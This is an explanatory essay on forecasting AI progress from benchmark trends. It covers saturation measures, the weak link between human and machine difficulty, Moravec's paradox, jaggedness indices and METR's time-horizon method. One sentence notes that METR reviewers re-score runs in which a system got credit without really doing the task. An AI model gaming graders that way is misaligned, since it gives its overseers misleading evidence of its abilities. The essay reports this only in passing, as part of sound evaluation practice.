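# Forecasting AI from Benchmark Trends When Human Difficulty Does Not Predict Machine Difficulty

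## Benchmarks, trend lines and two meanings of difficulty

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The tasks can be exam questions, programming problems or puzzles about pictures, and the score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. MMLU, for instance, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 16,000 questions. Developers test each new system on many of the same benchmarks as its predecessors, so the scores record progress over time. Forecasters extrapolate from these scores to estimate when AI will reach a higher level of ability. The most ambitious target is full human-level performance, which means matching competent people at every kind of cognitive task, not only on average.

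A forecast based on benchmark trends is most reliable if machines master tasks in roughly the order in which people find them hard. Readers can then infer from a machine's success on hard tasks that it can also do easier ones. If machines master tasks in some other order, the trend line may still rise smoothly, but it is harder to infer from a given score what else they can do.

### From scores to dates

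A benchmark score has a floor and a ceiling, so it cannot rise at a constant rate for ever. At first nearly all the tasks lie beyond the systems of the day and the score barely moves. It climbs fast while systems pass through the level of ability at which most of the tasks sit, then slows when only a few stubborn ones remain. The result is an S-shape, and the usual formula for it is the logistic curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write it as

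$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the system's capability, $D$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha$ is larger when the benchmark's tasks bunch closely together in difficulty. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The curve is simpler when the score is converted to odds (tasks passed for every task failed), because each equal step in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor. Suppose the best system scores 20% at the start of 2025 and 50% at the start of 2026. The odds have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. If capability keeps growing at that pace, the odds will reach 4:1 (a score of 80%) at the start of 2027, 16:1 (94%) at the start of 2028 and 64:1 (98%) at the start of 2029. The score would pass 90%, or odds of 9:1, in August 2027. A straight line through the same two scores would reach an impossible 110% at the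 start of 2028.

Real scores follow the S-shape less neatly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted curves to the best score to date on five benchmarks. A logistic curve was the best fit for MMLU and for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with ceilings of 94% and 92%. A straight line was the best fit for two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. For the programming benchmark HumanEval, the best fit was another S-shaped curve, with a ceiling of 104%. Each fit used only seven to ten points, and on MMLU the logistic curve fit only slightly better than the line. With so little data, it is hard to tell the middle of an S-shaped curve from a straight line. The case for an S-shape therefore rests more on scores being bounded than on how closely it matches past results.

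A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation: the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of system may later pull ahead on it. Matching human performance is not part of the definition, because several systems can all outscore people and still differ from one another.

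To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the first and fifth best scores by its statistical uncertainty to get $R$. Their saturation index is $e^{-R^2}$, which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more. That count depends on a judgement call. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the formula treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the first and fifth best scores on such a test are 92% and 90%, the index is about 0.78, which is high saturation. With all 10,000 questions counted, it is practically zero. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changes with this choice, so it is safer to rely on than the count.

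*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that after a benchmark is saturated, transcripts of correctly solved tasks still contain signs of how capable a system is, although methods for reading those signs fail under some changes of conditions. Most forecasters use only scores, so a saturated benchmark is no longer useful to them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which systems solve the easy items first, the share of items that still distinguish systems shrinks, and evaluators have to write a harder test.

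A forecaster can turn a series of saturated benchmarks into a date by putting them on one scale of difficulty, plotting the capability of the best systems on that scale against time, and extending the line. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that the best systems gained about 0.55 units a year. They extended the line from roughly 2.65 for GPT-5, a leading system of 2025, to about 4.4 in October 2028. The forecaster must then decide where on the scale the target sits, which is the weak step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of the field, acknowledges that similar extrapolations have done reasonably well elsewhere, as with Moore's law for computer chips, but calls the relationship between benchmark scores and general intelligence unclear.

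### Easy for whom?

*The Benchmark Ceiling* uses "easy" to mean easy for a machine, describing items that systems can solve by pattern-matching, memorisation or broad generalisation from training data. It is close to true by definition that systems solve these items first, but the claim that they first solve the items *people* find easy is a factual one and could be false.

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people. Researchers measure it by the share of people who fail, the training the task requires, or the time a competent person spends on it. When they lack such records, they use a proxy. For example, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of digits a person must carry in a sum and the number of letters in an anagram to estimate the percentage of people who would fail. Machine difficulty is how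 hard a task is for AI systems, and researchers infer it only from which systems solve the task and how often.

Human and machine difficulty are only loosely related. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 language models four sets of exam questions with difficulty ratings from real students. They ranked the questions by difficulty for students and for models. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were unrelated, ranged from 0.13 for American medical licensing questions to 0.39 for school mathematics. The medical figure probably understates the link, because about three quarters of those questions were so easy that nine in ten models solved them, which left little variation in machine difficulty to compare with human difficulty.

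German medical exams provide stronger evidence, because the records cover nearly 120,000 sittings. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between human and model difficulty of 0.32 and 0.33 for the two stages of the exam. Of the 3,227 text questions in the earlier stage, 128 were answered incorrectly by at least 70% of students, and 93 by at least two of the leading models. Only 12 questions were in both groups. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about four, so human difficulty does help predict where models fail, though it is a poor guide to any single question.

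### Two senses of order

That contrast needs exact terms. Take one AI system, and let $h_i$ be the human difficulty of task $i$, $p_i$ the system's chance of solving it, and $\bar p(h)$ its mean chance over all tasks of human difficulty $h$. Difficulty can then be monotone, meaning that it keeps to one direction, in two senses:

$$\text{item by item: } h_i < h_j \Rightarrow p_i \ge p_j \qquad\quad \text{on average: } h < h' \Rightarrow \bar p(h) > \bar p(h')$$

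Human difficulty could predict machine difficulty for every task or only on average. If it does so for every task, then given any two tasks, the system is at least as likely to solve the one people find easier. If it does so only on average, the system's mean success rate falls as human difficulty rises, but individual tasks may be exceptions.

Zhou and colleagues found that success fell as human difficulty rose in nearly every case they examined, yet even the strongest models failed some very simple items. Those models, released between 2020 and 2023, are long out of date, but the pattern also appears in newer data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. METR had timed people on the tasks and had AI systems attempt each one repeatedly. If a task's length determined a system's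 chance of solving it, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length therefore averages over many tasks that the system nearly always solves and many that it nearly always fails.

### Ten tasks, one score

A test is a Guttman scale if anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. It is named after the social scientist Louis Guttman, who described it in the 1940s. The total score on such a test determines exactly which items a test-taker passed. The high jump comes close, because an athlete who has cleared one height can almost always clear any lower one.

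Now take ten tasks, ranked from 1 (easiest for people) to 10 (hardest), and three AI systems that each solve six.

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| B | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | 6 |

System A fits a Guttman scale. If its successors do too, a forecaster who expects the next system to score 7 knows that it will add task 7. System A can already solve a new task that people find harder than task 3 and easier than task 4, although nobody has tested it. The first system to solve task 10 will solve all the others too. The forecaster cannot tell from A's score when these gains will come, because ranks do not measure how much harder one task is than the next. For machines, the step from task 6 to task 7 may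 be tiny or enormous.

The forecaster can still extrapolate system B's total score. If scores have been rising by one task a year, B's trend line reaches 10 in the same year as A's. But a score of 6 now fits 210 different sets of solved tasks instead of one. Even if the next system can solve every task B can, the seventh task it solves could be 2, 5, 6 or 8. B solves task 10 but not task 2, so success on a harder task does not guarantee success on an easier one. B also solves three of the five easier tasks and three of the five harder ones, so the human ranking does not help predict its results even on average.

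System C resembles the exam data more closely. It solves four of the five easier tasks and two of the five harder ones. For a new task from the easier half, a forecaster can reasonably put the odds of success at about four to one, but the system will sometimes fail on a task that any person would call simple.

### Item response theory

B's results may look disorderly only because the columns follow the human ranking. If every AI system masters the tasks in the order 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 10, and only then the rest, putting the columns in that order makes B fit a Guttman scale as well as A does, with machine difficulty in place of human difficulty. Item response theory is a family of statistical methods for finding such an order and the distances along it. These methods estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, from which test-takers solved which items.

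Its simplest version, the Rasch model, applies the logistic curve to single tasks. A system of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\beta$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

If a system of ability 2 attempts three tasks of difficulty 0, 2 and 4, its chances of success are 88%, 50% and 12%, for an expected score of 50%. At ability 3, the chances are 95%, 73% and 27%, and the expected score is 65%. At abilities 4, 5 and 6, the expected score is 79%, 89% and 95%. The gain from each extra unit of ability shrinks from 15 points to 6 because the system is on the upper bend of the S-shaped curve formed by averaging its chances on the single tasks.

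$\theta$ and $\beta$ are not directly observable, so a computer searches for the values that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. If systems consistently solve task 9 and fail task 2, the fit gives task 9 the lower difficulty, regardless of how hard people find it.

The method has two limits that matter for forecasting. The first is that the Rasch model assumes a single order of difficulty for all systems. If A and B exist at the same time, and one solves task 2 but not task 9 while the other does the reverse, no single order fits both, and the model can only account for the conflict as chance. The second limit, which is harder to get around, is that a task no system has ever solved gives almost no evidence of how difficult it is for machines, except that it is too difficult now. Ho and colleagues had a similar problem with whole benchmarks. Their difficulty estimates for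 the newest ones, on which few systems had done well, were the most uncertain and probably too high.

Long-range forecasts are about tasks that no system can yet do. For those tasks, the forecaster has little to go on except human difficulty, and so has to assume that tasks harder for humans are also harder for machines, either on average or item by item, depending on the forecast.

Some forecasts need neither the average order nor the item order. Next year's score on the same benchmark depends on whether the trend continues, not on how humans rank the tasks. A forecast of what share of day-long jobs AI will complete in 2028 needs the average order. So does any time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a system completes with a stated probability. A forecast about a particular unsolved task needs the item order, or something close to it, as does the argument that a system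 able to do very hard things must also be able to do easier ones. A forecast of full human-level performance needs it too, because that standard allows no exceptions. A successor to system B, for example, could reach 9 out of 10 and still fail task 2.

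## Tasks hard for people and easy for machines, and the reverse

Long before language models existed, researchers were building machines that resembled system B, which solves task 10 but not task 2.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

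*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) reports that by 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year college students. When laboratories attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that found and moved the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

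Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things very efficiently. Almost everyone has these skills, so people rarely admire them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are not very good at it and find it hard. On this view, how hard people find a task depends on how well evolution prepared them for it, not on how much computation it needs.

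If Moravec's paradox were literally true, machines would first master the tasks people find hardest, and forecasters could use human difficulty as an inverse guide to AI progress. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and that AI researchers tend to overlook tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Neither group makes an interesting research problem, so researchers focus on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

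Suppose that 40 out of 100 tasks are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people and 10 are easy only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then +0.6 across all 100 tasks, but −1 across the 20 that are easy for only one group. The exam data of Li and colleagues and of Cirkel and colleagues support Narayanan here, since the correlations they found were weak but all positive. Still, despite the positive correlation in the example, machines fail ten tasks that people find easy, so they don't reach full human-level performance.

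Narayanan also doubts that evolution explains much about which tasks are hard for machines. Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) sharply improved object recognition, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s and graphics chips that made them practical. Recognising objects became easier for machines within a couple of years, while its difficulty for people stayed the same. The evolutionary account may well explain why people find seeing easy, but it could not have predicted when machines would improve.

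### The jagged frontier

The modern name for uneven ability, the "jagged frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then the leading model), or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to use it.

Some of the consultants worked through 18 realistic tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing and marketing a new product. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. Others received a business problem that the researchers had chosen because the model tended to get it wrong. It required combining figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews. On this problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely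 to reach the correct answer than those without.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded that tasks which seem equally difficult to a professional can lie on opposite sides of a "jagged technological frontier". The phrase is now used more broadly than their evidence supports. They measured people working with GPT-4, not the model alone, and their result outside the frontier came from a single problem chosen so that the model would fail. The experiment showed that such problems existed for GPT-4, but not how common they were. GPT-4 is also several generations out of date, so its particular failures are now only of historical interest.

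### The position in late 2026

There is now little doubt that machines can do things people find extremely hard. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

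The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of what Claude can do with an expert guiding it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and then moving to one where he might be able to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that Alpöge considers crucial.

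*AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that, in the same project, an attempt at a version of the proof that people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians who find a proof can usually explain it to their colleagues, but the comparison is not entirely fair because none has ever had to explain a proof this long.

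Among tasks that nearly everyone can do, machines fail most clearly at physical ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. This fits Moravec's paradox, now nearly four decades old, with two complications. First, the robots are not the systems that prove theorems, so the contrast describes AI as a field better than it describes any one machine. Second, full human-level performance concerns cognitive tasks, and some of the robots' failures may be mechanical. A robot that drops a plate may have misjudged where the plate was, which is a cognitive failure, or its hand may not be good enough to hold the plate.

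AI failures at mental tasks that people find easy tend not to last. On GAIA, a set of conceptually simple questions, people scored 92% in 2023 and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, but later systems have closed much of that gap. Margondai and colleagues list several strengths that people still have, including staying coherent through long jobs, handling new kinds of problems and knowing when they are wrong. Most of the figures in that paper come from systems released between 2023 and 2025, so they do not establish that the models of autumn 2026 still fail in these ways.

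The gap in learning is the least likely to have closed since then. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. People also keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a model trained on one new subject after another tends to lose some of its earlier abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

### Domains, neighbouring tasks and wording

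Researchers use "jaggedness" for several patterns that affect forecasts differently. One is a gap between whole domains, as when a system is strong in mathematics and weak in household work. A trend line from the strong domain gives little information about the weak one. Time horizons, for example, differ considerably between domains.

AI systems can also perform differently on similar tasks within one domain. On METR's software tasks, for example, systems had very different success rates on tasks of the same length. These differences harm forecasts about single tasks more than forecasts of average performance.

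Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, found both patterns in one test. They gave 30 versions of language models 155 open-ended science questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model kept proposing ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of valid ideas. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and less well in nanoscience. The strongest models also produced long lists for some questions and very short ones for others, while weak models produced short lists throughout. Some of that contrast arises because a model that averages three ideas has much less room to fall below its average than one that averages thirty. These models have also since been superseded.

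Mathur and colleagues call the variation between questions "prompt-level", a term that makes it easy to confuse with a third pattern, in which rewording a question changes a system's answer. Zhou and colleagues tested for this third pattern by rewording the same questions. The newer models in their set were more consistent than the older ones, but some inconsistency remained at every level of difficulty. When a system is sensitive to wording, its benchmark score depends partly on how the questions happen to be phrased. Averaging over several phrasings reduces that problem but doesn't reduce gaps between domains or between tasks.

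### A number for unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure for gaps between domains. Their paper, from Google DeepMind, compares a system's score $x_i$ on each task $i$ with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of human scores:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

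Here $z_i$ is how many human standard deviations the system is above or below the human mean. Capping $z_i$, for instance at 3 and −3, stops a single superhuman result from dominating. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of these values over all $N$ tasks. It is zero if the system has the same $z_i$ on every task, however good or bad it is overall.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two Google models and two tests. The tests are AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students, and a set of visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI series.

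| | AIME score | $z$ | Puzzle score | $z$ | Mean $z$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the two $z$ values. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than about 97% of the competition's entrants but worse than about 84% of people on the puzzles. Its successor passed the human mean on the puzzles, and $J$ fell by 0.6.

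Saturation accounts for part of that fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within two points of full marks in mathematics, so it had little room to improve there. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have $z$ values of 2.50 and 1.57, and so a $J$ of 0.47, however uneven its abilities were beyond what the tests measure. A falling $J$ can therefore mean that a system's abilities have become more even, or only that its scores have approached the benchmarks' maximum.

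The result also depends on whose scores set the baseline. The mathematics scores come from selected students and the puzzle scores from a broader group. Compared with adults in general, Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost certainly reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its $J$ to about 2.0. Because $J$ uses average scores for each domain, it also cannot measure gaps between similar tasks, so a system with a $J$ of zero could still fail simple items in every domain.

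### Pockets and holes

Gaps between similar tasks are the subject of an economic model by Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. The model arranges tasks along a line, so that similar tasks are close together. At scattered points on the line the system has the correct answer. Between those points the correct answer drifts up and down at random, and the system estimates it by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. For a task at position $x$ between known points $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is

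$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the length of the gap. It is therefore small for tasks close to a known point and large for tasks in the middle of a long gap.

Gans compares the known points to the pillars of a bridge whose planks sag between them. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise run into a system's weak areas more often than they would if they met every area equally often. If the known points are scattered completely at random, the average gap around a user's task is twice the average gap overall.

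In the model, a more capable system has more known points. Doubling their density shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Errors shrink everywhere, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on spans four times as long as the others. Gans concludes that scaling reduces errors without making them relatively more even. Benchmark averages can improve smoothly while surprising failures continue.

How much this should worry a forecaster depends on the standard the system has to meet. Suppose a user tolerates an expected squared error of up to 1. On the original bridge, the error exceeds that limit in the middle 5.7 metres of each long span, which together make up 57% of the bridge. After the doubling, the error on the longer spans peaks at exactly 1, so the whole bridge meets the standard, although it is as uneven as before in relative terms. If the points are scattered randomly, some gaps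 will always be much longer than average, so the share of failed tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The remaining failures hardly affect a forecast of average performance, but they matter a great deal if the standard allows no exceptions.

The model is less suited to changes of wording, because its correct answer differs from one point on the line to the next, while rewording a question leaves the correct answer unchanged. It also assumes that new known points are equally likely to appear anywhere on the line. Gans notes that regions that receive fewer points than others can stay hard even for very large systems.

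### Where the unevenness comes from

Training data is the most obvious reason some regions would receive fewer points. The internet holds a vast amount of text, code and mathematics, but few detailed records of how it feels to fold a shirt. There is direct evidence that familiarity helps. Margondai and colleagues report that models given only the written description of a software bug can name the faulty file far more often in the projects behind SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, than in other projects. This suggests the models had memorised parts of those projects. But data cannot be the whole explanation, because no training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

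Automatic rewards may explain more of that case. Developers train models by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that a program marks as correct, which works for tasks such as formal proofs and code with tests. Narayanan suggests that legal reasoning lags behind chess because no program can instantly judge a million legal arguments. When he wrote that in January 2026, he also called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. The proofs of that autumn have made this view outdated for mathematics, but they fit his explanation well, because Lean gives immediate and accurate feedback.

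The effects of rewards and data are difficult to separate because mathematics and code have plenty of both. The unreadable version of the Riemann proof hints that rewards may matter more. Models have read a vast number of well-written mathematical papers, but no program can reliably grade whether a proof is clear, and the project failed to produce a clear one. The proof's length could also explain the failure, so one case cannot settle the matter. Morris and colleagues also suspect that training with automatic rewards increases unevenness, and they suggest calculating $J$ at different stages of training. A rise in $J$ after reward training would be much better evidence than a comparison of finished models.

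Feedback has to be quick and inexpensive to repeat as well as accurate, so automatic grading is not enough by itself. In household work, for example, a camera can often confirm that a robot has put a plate in the cupboard, but each attempt takes time and may break the plate.

Moravec himself attributed the weakness of robots to poor perception, which he traced to a shortage of computing power. He expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook meals between about 2000 and 2010, and he estimated that imitating the whole brain would take ten trillion operations per second. A single modern AI chip far exceeds that figure, yet robots still fail most household tasks, so computing power cannot have been the only obstacle. Perception has improved quickly in some areas, as the Gemini results on visual puzzles suggest. Poor perception probably still limits robots, but it cannot explain failures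 on text-only tasks.

Lack of lasting memory may be one reason models fail at long jobs. A new employee remembers last week's mistakes, while a model normally starts each session with only the notes someone gave it. An older comparison of AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks fits this idea. With two hours, the agents scored about four times as high as the people, but with 32 hours the people scored twice as high as the agents. The people may have pulled ahead because they learned as they went, or because the agents' errors accumulated.

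Vending-Bench, a simulation of a small business, provides a more specific test. Every model tested on it in 2025 sometimes fell into a loop of failures and did not recover. These breakdowns had no clear relationship to when the models' working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them. Margondai and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of coherence, which is more a description of the failure than an explanation.

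If missing data and missing rewards are the main causes, developers can reduce a particular weakness by collecting examples of the task or building a way to grade attempts at it. The order in which the gaps close would then depend on cost and commercial interest, which human difficulty does not measure. Morris and colleagues expect AI abilities to remain uneven, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

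### A human yardstick

Someone might object that machines look uneven only because people drew up the scale. On a scale that treated arithmetic as elementary, the human mind would look very uneven too. Moravec gives the example of William Shanks, who spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits of pi by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989, a computer calculated more than a billion digits within a few months.

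Morris and colleagues accept much of this objection. They describe jaggedness as inherently anthropocentric. Because no individual is equally good at everything, they compare systems with groups of people rather than individuals. On their index, a system is smooth when its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, though this does not imply that the human pattern is better or more natural.

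Even so, unevenness in human skills causes less trouble for prediction than unevenness in AI systems. People differ most in specialised skills, such as surgery or number theory, and share a broad base of ordinary ones. An employer who hires a number theorist can assume that she can follow a conversation, learn the way to her office and remember the next day what she was told. An AI system's success in number theory does not justify the same assumptions, because its strengths do not rest on that shared base.

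Forecasters also cannot avoid human standards by choosing another measure of difficulty. A forecast of full human-level performance requires a human standard, because a machine that does worse than people on an ordinary task has not reached that level, even if the task only seems easy because of human evolution. For other forecasts, machine difficulty would be a better scale, but forecasters still have to use a human measure for tasks that no system has yet solved. They now rely most on the time a task takes a skilled person.

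## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

Working time is a convenient measure of difficulty because an experienced programmer can often estimate how long a job would take, years before an AI system can do it. Hours are also easy to understand, unlike the 2.65 units of capability that Ho and colleagues estimated for GPT-5.

METR, whose software tasks Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, bases a series of measurements on human working time. For each AI system, it estimates a time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks the system has a given chance of completing, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that the time horizon of the best systems had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

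### From timed experts to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues started with a set of 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a professional anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. In one three-second task, the test-taker picks out which of four files is a shell script, and the file names make the answer obvious. Another task takes just under an hour and involves writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules worked out from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. A program can grade every task without human judgment.

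METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. One very slow attempt raises this less than it would raise an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours rather than two and a half. METR had no such timings for 21 tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

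Next, each AI system attempts every task several times, eight in the original study and six in more recent ones. When the grading program gives a score on a continuous scale, METR converts it to a pass or a fail by comparing it with what a competent person achieved. Reviewers also look for runs in which the system got credit without really doing the task, and re-score them.

METR now has, for each system, a human time and a set of passes and failures for every task. It fits a success curve to them, which gives the system's chance of success $p$ on a task that takes a human expert a time $t$:

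$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

This is the logistic curve of the Rasch model with the logarithm of human time in place of a difficulty estimated from the systems' own results. The symbol $\beta$ has a new job here: it is the steepness of the curve, and the fit chooses it along with $h$. The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$, so they are even when $t=h$, and $h$ is therefore the 50% time horizon. Solving for the time at which the chance of success is some other $p$ gives

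$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% chance, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1, or a quarter. Take a system with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes. If $\beta$ is 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter of 120 minutes, which is 30 minutes. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the 80% horizon is only a sixteenth of 120 minutes, or 7.5 minutes. The same two curves give these chances at other lengths:

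| Human time of the task | Chance of success if β = 1 | Chance of success if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

Both systems have a two-hour horizon, but task length predicts success much better on the steeper curve, where it is a good guide to whether the system will solve a task. On the flatter curve, making a task sixteen times as long, from 30 minutes to 8 hours, only lowers the chance of success from two in three to one in three. If $\beta$ were zero, the curve would be horizontal, and human time would not predict success at all. The 50% horizon alone does not show how steep the curve is, so the 80% horizon is also useful. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1.

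The last step is to plot each system's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. If $\beta$ stays constant, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must grow at the same rate. The two doubling times are nearly equal, which suggests that success curves moved towards longer tasks without becoming much steeper or flatter.

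### Whose two hours?

A system's two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time, not how long the system takes to complete them. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR's task times also come from experts who know their trade but have never seen the project before, so they resemble a freelancer or a new employee more than someone who has maintained the same program for years. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A job that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

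Errors in the human times affect the trend much less than they affect any single horizon. If every human time in the data is three times too long, every horizon is also three times too long, so all the points on the chart move up by the same distance and the slope of the line does not change. The same applies to the choice of tasks. If METR happened to pick tasks that are unusually easy for machines, all the systems would look better together. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in the horizon of any particular model.

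METR treats each human time as exactly known, although some rest on very few attempts or on guesses. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

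METR's average times also leave out failed attempts. Of the 558 human attempts on the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, only 286 succeeded. People who gave up or got it wrong might well have needed more time than those who succeeded, so the averages are probably too short. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

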